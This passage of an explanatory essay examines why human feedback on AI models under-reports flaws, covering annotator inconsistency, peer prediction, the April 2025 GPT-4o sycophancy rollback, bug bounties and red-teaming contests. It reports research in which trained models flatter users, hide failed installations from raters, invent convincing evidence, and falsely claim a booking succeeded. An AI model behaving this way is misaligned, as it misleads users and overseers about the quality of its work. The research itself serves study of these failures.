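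In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In the first, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and a model at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second, people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale, and a typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to about a third of the similar prompts they rated.

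The less consistent half of annotators also rated harm about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise, and that averaging gives unstable, permissive judgments as much weight as stable ones.

This is the best recent evidence that annotators tend to be lenient, but it is only a correlation between leniency and inconsistency. The scale may explain part of it, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Strict annotators are not necessarily right, since nobody knows the true harm of a prompt. The study also did not vary pay or checks, so it cannot show what made some annotators both lenient and inconsistent.

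*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether annotators give the same answer when they judge the same item twice. This would catch random clicking but miss an annotator who approves every response with a subtle flaw, because those answers would be consistent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators who spend long periods with disturbing material might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If 20% of comparisons come from distressed annotators, and they pick the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would, that answer's overall win rate rises by 3 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 53%, for example, would lead the reward model to score it 0.12 points above the alternative. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions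 would not remove this gap.

This is a hypothesis, and its numbers are illustrative. Most evidence of distress comes from content moderators, and much less is known about people who compare AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that the preference for validation grows with exposure, but testing this would require records of individual annotators that only developers and their vendors hold.

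### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* scores an annotator's verdict by how well it predicts other annotators' verdicts. Unlike a majority bonus, it can reward a rare verdict. In a simple version, an annotator gains a point for matching a colleague's verdict on the same answer and loses a point for matching that colleague's verdict on a different, randomly chosen answer.

Suppose a fifth of answers contain a flaw and a colleague notices 20% of those flaws, so the colleague flags 4% of all answers. An annotator who reports a flaw has a 20% chance of matching the colleague on the same answer and a 4% chance on the other answer, for an average gain of 0.16 points. If the annotator passes the flawed answer instead, the chances of a match are 80% and 96%, for an average loss of 0.16 points. An annotator who passes every answer without reading it averages zero. Under the majority bonus, the annotator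 who noticed the flaw did better by passing the answer.

The method still fails for very subtle flaws. If colleagues notice a flaw only 2% of the time, reporting it loses 0.02 points on average, because colleagues are more likely to flag a random answer than the one with this flaw. Annotators can also score well by all relying on the same shallow cue, such as length, since that makes their verdicts easy to predict.

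*Carrot and Stick* (2024) adapts peer prediction to comparisons, so that an annotator loses money by lying if everyone else is honest. But annotators who all reverse their answers would earn as much as honest ones. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people played a peer-prediction game repeatedly and could see the possible payments. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better. Coordinating would be harder for annotators who never meet, and newer scoring rules are designed to make it unprofitable.

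Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees that honesty is the best strategy apply to an annotator's average score. Buyers often prefer to pay in other ways, such as a bonus for scoring above a threshold, and honesty may then no longer be the best strategy. The paper proposes a method that keeps honesty the best strategy under many such schemes when there are only two possible verdicts.

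### Planted flaws

Buyers can use test questions to reward unpopular criticism because they already know the right answers. But they tend to choose questions that nearly everyone gets right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from items with very high agreement, and Liu and colleagues selected pairs of answers on which a reward model was most certain. Such questions show which annotators are attentive, but they are unlikely to test for flaws that most people miss.

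A buyer can avoid this by planting a flaw in a sound answer, because the buyer then knows about the flaw even if every annotator misses it. Suppose annotators earn a bonus for flagging a planted flaw and an equal bonus for matching the majority on ordinary tasks, and cannot tell which flaws are planted. With *q* at 0.2, reporting flaws earns more on average than staying silent only if more than 37.5% of the flaws they notice are planted. If the bonus for planted flaws is ten times as large, the threshold falls to about 6%. The buyer also needs test answers without flaws, or annotators could collect the bonus by flagging everything.

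Annotators may learn to recognise the planted flaws, especially if the buyer reuses a small set. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred test questions. Their model also predicts that annotators will make just enough effort to reach a pass mark, so a more precise test lets them aim closer to the pass mark.

Planted flaws can also help a developer estimate how much criticism is missing from a rating and correct for it. If annotators flag 24 of 80 planted flaws, they probably report about 30% of similar natural ones. A developer could also use planted flaws to run the missing experiment. It would randomly assign annotators to a flat fee, a majority bonus or a bonus for catching planted flaws, give them all the same answers to review, and count the flaws they miss and the false alarms they raise.

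## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

Developers also collect ratings from users without paying them. ChatGPT's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, and nobody checks their judgment or rejects their work. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on these clicks. Three days later the company began to withdraw the update because of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

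### From training to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

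The account doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while user clicks favour the flattering answer by three points. The candid answer leads by 0.6 points if clicks carry a tenth of the total weight, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 if they carry three tenths.

In OpenAI's usual checks before the release, the new version generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the testing. OpenAI had discussed the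 risk of sycophancy before, but its release process included no test for it. The company weighed the good results against a few testers' impressions and decided to launch the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model, which was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

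User feedback had favoured agreeable answers, the kind of skew that missing criticism can produce. The launch decision was a separate failure, because OpenAI gave too little weight to doubts that testers had voiced. Making it safer or more rewarding for testers to speak up would therefore have changed little.

The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved.

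OpenAI promised to test new versions for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These changes make it easier for a few doubters to stop a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change the feedback itself by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps only if users eventually discover what was wrong with an answer.

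OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, so the best test of the explanation would be to train the same update without the click signal and see how much of the sycophancy remained. OpenAI did not mention such a test in its account.

### How training turns a skew into drift

When a developer trains a model on a biased score, the model changes and the bias can then grow, whereas a buyer who trusts such a score may choose the wrong product but does not change the product itself.

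Suppose 10% of a model's blunt answers are flawed and users report 80% of those flaws, so 8% of blunt answers draw a complaint. Suppose also that 20% of its flattering answers are flawed but users report only 20% of those flaws, so 4% of flattering answers draw a complaint. Training that reduces complaints will then produce more flattering answers, even though they are twice as likely to be flawed.

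| Share of flattering answers | Answers with a flaw | Answers with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 6% |
| 70% | 17% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 19% | 4.4% |

As training proceeds, complaints fall while flaws become more common. The gap between the true flaw rate and the visible one widens from 9 to 14.6 percentage points. Users remain just as likely to complain about each kind of answer, but the model gives more of the kind they rarely complain about.

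Discounting doesn't solve this if the developer applies the same correction to every answer. At the start, users report 40% of all flaws (6 out of every 15). A developer who knows this and divides both complaint rates by 0.4 will get the right total but conclude that 20% of blunt answers and 10% of flattering ones are flawed, when flattering answers are actually flawed more often. Dividing both rates by any other number would give the same order. After training, the old correction turns a complaint rate of 4.4% into 11%, so the developer will believe that flaws have become rarer. To get the order right, the developer needs a separate reporting rate for each kind of answer.

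Unequal reporting leads training to favour the worse answers only if the difference in reporting outweighs the difference in quality. If users reported more than 40% of the flaws in flattering answers, those answers would draw more complaints than blunt ones, and training would correctly favour the blunt ones.

### The mean-gap condition

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, so that the model can either agree or correct the user. For each such prompt, they compare the average scores that the reward model gives to the two kinds of answer:

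Δ(*x*) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*₁)] − E[*r*(*x*, *y*₀)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is an answer that agrees with the false belief, *y*₀ is one that corrects it, and *r* is the reward model's score. E is the average over answers of that kind that the model would have given before this training. A small amount of training makes agreement more common if the gap Δ is positive and less common if it is negative.

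The same calculation applies to blunt and flattering answers. If an answer scores 1 when nobody complains and 0 when somebody does, flattering answers average 0.96 and blunt ones 0.92, a gap of 0.04. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised version of training, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times its score, where β measures how hard the developer trains. If the reward model gives every answer the average score for its kind, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 69% at β = 20 and to 90% at β = 55. A small gap in scores can therefore have a large effect if training continues long enough.

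Under heavy training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreeing answers average 0.5, so light training (β = 0.1) slightly reduces agreement, from 50% to 49%. Heavy training (β = 1) instead raises agreement to 85%, because it concentrates on the rare answers that score 5.

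The analysis also shows how withheld criticism can shift the average score gap in favour of the agreeing answer. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is very harmful. The usual scoring system bases score differences on the odds of being chosen, so the agreeing answer is ahead by 0.2 points in each of the nine pairs and behind by 4.6 in the tenth. The average gap is −0.28 because the strong rejection in one pair outweighs the slight preference in the other nine. If raters withheld most of their criticism of the harmful answer and chose it 30% of the time, the average would become +0.10, and training would increase agreement.

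To measure how often the gap is positive, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The gap was positive, favouring agreement, for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

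Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a false belief and leaving all other scores unchanged. In the example of blunt and flattering answers, the penalty would be 0.04 points. This would keep the flattering share at 50% rather than reduce it, because the penalty is meant only to stop training from increasing that share. A developer would also have to detect agreement reliably and know when the user is wrong. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically and did not test it, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

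### Do people prefer agreement?

The simplest explanation for a positive gap is that people like being told they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had used in training. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

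Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user to answers that explained the mistake. The reward model for Claude 2 usually scored the explanation higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging somebody else's misconception and could not look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, it was probably because the answer persuaded them.

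Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but selecting the answers that its reward model scored highest reduced other kinds. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so that training cannot be the only cause.

Newer measurements make the preference look even weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to compare preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values.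 The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

When users made unfounded moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This difference fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share any misconception the prompt contains. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are also rating answers to their own prompts. The two datasets differ in many other ways, though, and nobody has tested the conjecture directly.

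Experiments also find that users prefer AI that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

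People's taste for sycophancy has limits. Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) noticed when answers became more sycophantic, and they rated heavy flattery as lower in quality than moderate support. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. In separate policy conversations, people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one (3.76 out of 5, against 4.41), but versions told to be more sycophantic satisfied them no more than the ordinary one did. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it.

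### Flaws that raters cannot see

Raters may approve a bad answer because they don't notice its flaws. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of what a model did. In its main example, an assistant tries to install two pieces of software and a person rates its work from a log. Suppose the first installation earns 1 point and a failed attempt at the second loses 5. If the log shows the failure, the rater gives the work −4. If the assistant suppresses the error messages, it appears never to have attempted the second installation. A trusting rater then gives the work 1 point, so training rewards the assistant for hiding the failure.

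Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, when the model leads raters to overestimate its work more than the best possible behaviour would, and also gets higher ratings. They prove that if raters' limited view causes training to produce a model that looks best but isn't, the model must show deceptive inflation, *overjustification*, or both. Overjustification means doing worse work to reassure raters, for instance by filling the log with unwanted detail to prove that an installation succeeded, so suspicious raters can cause problems too. Ratings would be right on average if raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly, much as prices are in Diamond and Verrecchia's market, but the paper calls this case unrealistic.

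Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how a model's training affects the judgments of real evaluators. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. A *false acceptance* means passing flawed work.

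| Task and source of reward | False acceptances, before → after | All errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, although the answers were barely more correct. The question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests even when it was wrong. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

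Reluctance to complain probably does not explain these results. Evaluators of the passages earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, whether they approved or rejected the answer. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540). The effort needed to find a flaw did matter, since three minutes is too short to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words. The experiment therefore shows that unseen flaws alone can produce an upward drift, at least with the small models it used.

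A simulation comes closer to the ChatGPT case. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, and after training it often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

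In another setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and behaved well with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in average ratings. A language model played the users, so the experiment shows what training can exploit, but not how many real users would reward such answers.

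### Complaints that nobody clicks

Users may also notice a flaw and not bother to click a feedback button. *UXBench* (2026) counts signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants. Users repeated a question 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, but clicked "dislike" only 65 times. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), software developers using a chat tool clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, although the tone of their messages leaned negative.

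*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that users often give negative feedback in later messages of a conversation but rarely give praise. Telling the model about a mistake may produce a better answer, whereas clicking a feedback button brings the user little immediate benefit. A developer who trains only on clicks therefore misses much of this written criticism. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions as a reward, which cannot record criticism at all.

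Feedback can be rare without being biased. If users reported one flaw in a hundred regardless of the answer's style, training would still rank blunt and flattering answers correctly. The effort of complaining can explain sycophancy only if flattery makes people less willing to complain. That is plausible, but none of these counts covers blunt and flattering answers separately.

Some answers attract more feedback than others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a chatty one, however much they like it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a statistical correction whose estimates of overall quality came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true value in a simulation. However, correcting the overall estimate would not fix a wrong ranking.

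OpenAI's trial gives one reason to doubt that the effort of complaining was the main cause. In its A/B tests, the company also looks at side-by-side comparisons, in which choosing either answer takes the same effort. If users preferred the new version in those comparisons too, the effort of complaining cannot explain that preference. OpenAI described the results only in general terms, so outsiders cannot check whether they did.

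### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanation that people miss the flaws has the best experimental support of the three, because Wen and colleagues measured false acceptances before and after training. People's preference for agreement is well documented, but it is modest in most datasets and has limits. The explanation that users notice flaws in flattering answers but don't bother to report them is the least tested.

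More click data alone may not settle the matter. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a related result about users who choose repeatedly between options. If a user mistakes a fixed share of bad outcomes for good ones, their choices look exactly like those of an unbiased user who really gets better outcomes. An observer can sometimes tell the two apart by causing failures and watching whether the user then chooses differently. This works for confirmation bias, where people ignore evidence against what they already believe, but it can fail for biases that don't depend on beliefs.

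A more direct experiment would plant the same errors in blunt and flattering versions of an answer and show them to the people who had asked the question. One random group could choose whether to rate each answer, as on ChatGPT. A second would have to rate every answer, and a third would do the same with the errors marked. If the flattering version's advantage disappeared in the second group, the effort of rating would be the main cause. If it disappeared only in the third, the cause would be that people had not noticed the errors. If it remained in the third group, that would mean people preferred flattery despite knowing about the errors.

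None of the studies described here made all of these comparisons. Wen and colleagues required a verdict on every answer but did not vary how flattering the answers were. Naveed and Fain varied sycophancy but measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and they call for research that examines both in the same conversation. OpenAI could run part of the experiment on ChatGPT by asking a random sample of users to rate every answer and comparing their verdicts with the clicks that other users volunteer.

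## Bug bounties and red-teaming contests

A bug bounty pays people for the faults they report, so it should bring out criticism that ChatGPT's unpaid feedback button misses. Software companies have long used bounties to find security flaws, such as a way to read another customer's data, and AI developers now run them too. Red-teaming contests also offer prizes for getting a model to misbehave.

Like short sellers, bounty hunters profit from faults that others have missed. But a share price combines the views of buyers and sellers, whereas a bounty pays only for faults. A tester who searches for a month and finds the product sound earns nothing and has nothing to file. The company also usually decides which reports count and how much to pay for them, while a short seller can profit without the company's approval.

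Bounty reports contain no praise, so the favourable bias comes from people taking a short list of them as evidence that the product is safe.

### What an empty list means

Suppose a company believes there is a 30% chance that its product has a serious flaw. It opens a bounty and receives no reports. If searchers had an 80% chance of finding such a flaw, the chance that it existed and everyone missed it was 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the chance that there was no flaw was 0.7. The probability of a flaw is now 0.06 out of 0.76, or about 8%. If searchers had only a 20% chance of finding the flaw, the probability is now 0.24 out of 0.94, or about 26%.

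A company that assumes a thorough search when few people looked will therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of three. Diamond and Verrecchia's market maker also has to interpret silence, but knows how often pessimists are unable to sell, whereas a company with a bounty doesn't know how many hours people spent searching. If each skilled tester has a 5% chance of finding the flaw and they all search independently, it takes about 31 testers for a 0.8 probability that at least one finds it, while four or five give about 0.2. Testers who use the same tools tend to look in the same places, so the number needed may be much higher.

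### Google's higher rewards

Higher pay should make an absence of reported flaws more informative if it leads people to search harder. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, using internal records from Google, where they worked. In July 2024, Google's main bounty programme raised its rewards, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in the most sensitive products roughly tripled, from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive products stayed the same.

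The researchers compared the period from January 2023 to June 2024 with the six months after the change. They counted only distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities. There were 957, reported by 487 people.

| Flaws | Found per month, before → after | Average payment, before → after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
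| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The elasticity is the percentage increase in flaws found divided by the percentage increase in the average payment. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the payment doubles the number of flaws found.

Reports of top-tier flaws responded most to pay. Google received three more of them a month than before, and their share of all reported flaws rose from about 1% to 7%. Their elasticity was 7.2, but this estimate is very imprecise because there were few such reports (the interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4). Reports of severe flaws responded to pay hardly more than reports in general, so whether money brings in the most valuable reports depends on how one measures value.

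Average payments are also an imperfect measure of the reward on offer. Two other Google programmes kept their reward tables unchanged, yet their average payment rose by 76%, perhaps because the mix of reports changed.

People who had already taken part before July 2024 reported more top-tier flaws and submitted more exceptional reports than they had before. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small, unusually productive group of them accounted for much of the growth in the overall total. None of this group had moved from another Google programme. Wang and colleagues suggest that higher pay attracts professionals, who choose where to spend their time, but makes little difference to people who stumble on a flaw while using a product.

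A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the raise. Google rewrites its software constantly, so the number of undiscovered flaws changes too. In October 2024 it also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products, which brought its own publicity. When the researchers left out cloud flaws, the total no longer rose, though the numbers of top-tier flaws and exceptional reports still did. They also checked for a sudden jump in July and found one for top-tier flaws but not for the total.

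The two programmes with unchanged rewards had no significant rise in any kind of flaw, which supports the pay explanation, although those programmes cover different software. Labelling may also be a problem, because Google's reviewers decide which reports are exceptional and which tier a flaw belongs to, and Google redrew its product categories in the same month as it raised the rewards.

The study can't show how many flaws remain, or whether Google's own engineers would have found the reported ones anyway. But many of the top-tier flaws reported after July 2024 had probably existed for some time. If so, the earlier list of reported flaws was short partly because of what Google paid for reports.

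### Faults that pay and faults that don't

OpenAI has raised its rewards for reporting security flaws twice in under two years. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that the top reward rose from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. In November 2026, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The basic reward for an exceptional finding is still capped at $100,000, but bonuses for well-documented reports and loyal testers can bring the total to $172,000.

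These payments are for security flaws, which let someone get past a barrier, for instance to read private data. Harmful or misaligned behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice or acting against the user's wishes, can occur even when every barrier holds. OpenAI's first bounty programme excluded such behaviour. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

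In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty that pays for reports of some of this behaviour. It covers outsiders hijacking an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own), if the result can be reproduced at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material. The public programme still excludes *jailbreaks*, which get a model to break its developer's rules, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological risks. The journalist Tom Quinn puts the maximum safety reward at $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security flaws at the time.

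OpenAI considers other faults case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. The flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update would have been hard to submit under these rules because it was a general tendency, visible only across many conversations.

OpenAI's rules are fairly typical. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. About 40% ran a bounty, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, as did nine of the ten that mentioned model theft. But only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. The figures were ten of 22 for harmful or insecure output and one of seven for hallucinations (false statements that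 a model presents as fact).

Of the 33 bounties with public reward information for AI faults, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. The larger gap is between the kinds of problems that are reported publicly and the kinds that companies accept. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported incidents involving these companies, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident figures lean towards newsworthy cases, so the true mismatch may be smaller.

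Companies have a reasonable case for these exclusions. A chatbot can produce any number of wrong answers, and paying for each one would cost a lot and teach the developer little. Some companies told testers that such output is expected behaviour or that they could not reproduce it reliably. But a bounty provides no information about the kinds of fault it excludes. If nobody can report the flaw in the earlier example, the lack of reports leaves its probability at 30%.

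### A contest with sponsors

Contests can pay people for finding behaviour that a standing bounty doesn't cover. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, runs an online arena where people compete to make models break their rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company launched its largest contest so far in October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents in simulated settings, and new scenarios appeared each week until 2 November.

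In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some models within minutes and usually broke even the best-defended ones within about a day. The top performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have become much harder to break since then. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test them, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.

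The number of successful attacks falls when models become harder to break or when fewer people try to break them, but only the first change makes models safer. If models become twice as hard to break and half as many people try, successes might fall by three-quarters, and anyone who attributes the whole fall to better defences will overestimate the improvement.

An organiser who records failed attempts can avoid part of this problem. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 0.3%. This estimate applies only to people as skilled as the contestants and to the version of the model they attacked. Bug bounties rarely produce such an estimate because testers don't report their failures.

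Outsiders also see only some of the results. Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards, and participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Secrecy is sensible when the findings could help attackers, but it prevents the public from knowing, as the developer does, whether testers found anything.

### What testers risk

People who test a model without the developer's invitation may lose access to it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading developers' terms of service prohibited most research into sensitive flaws, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A developer could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, which would also stop the researcher's other work with the model.

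The researchers knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from opening new accounts. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

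Testers also face legal risk. American law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get around technical protection for copyrighted work. It is unclear how these laws apply to testing an AI model. Some developers promised not to sue researchers who acted in good faith. But Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith, so a researcher whose findings would embarrass either company could hardly rely on its promise.

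Longpre and colleagues propose two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue anyone who follows its published disclosure rules, and it is not the sole judge of whether they acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close these researchers' accounts. To distinguish them from people with bad intentions, universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could review appeals after a suspension. The legal promise would cover only lawsuits by the developer, which can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

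The paper's evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers who test AI models, so it can't show how common suspensions were or how much research they prevented. The paper acknowledges that this evidence also leaves out anyone the risks had deterred from testing. Those who continued reported choosing safer work, such as testing milder prompts or text instead of images. A developer could therefore receive a steady flow of reports but few about its most sensitive faults.

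Legal protection has improved since then. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. In the 2025 survey by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI contained a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise that its customers can choose to adopt. Customers that do so agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some restrictive terms, and support researchers whom third parties sue. The promise covers only systems that the customer owns or controls, and HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions.

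Disclosure terms can also keep criticism from the public. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes Anthropic's policy, which tells researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have received notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. A delay gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, and security researchers commonly accept about 90 days. But until the delay ends, customers may assume that no flaw has been found.

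### When reports become too cheap

A bounty can also attract too much criticism. AI tools let people produce plausible reports of flaws with little effort, and a company has to read each report before rejecting it. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, restructured its bounty programme in July 2026 after a sharp rise in weak submissions. Some other programmes had already shut down.

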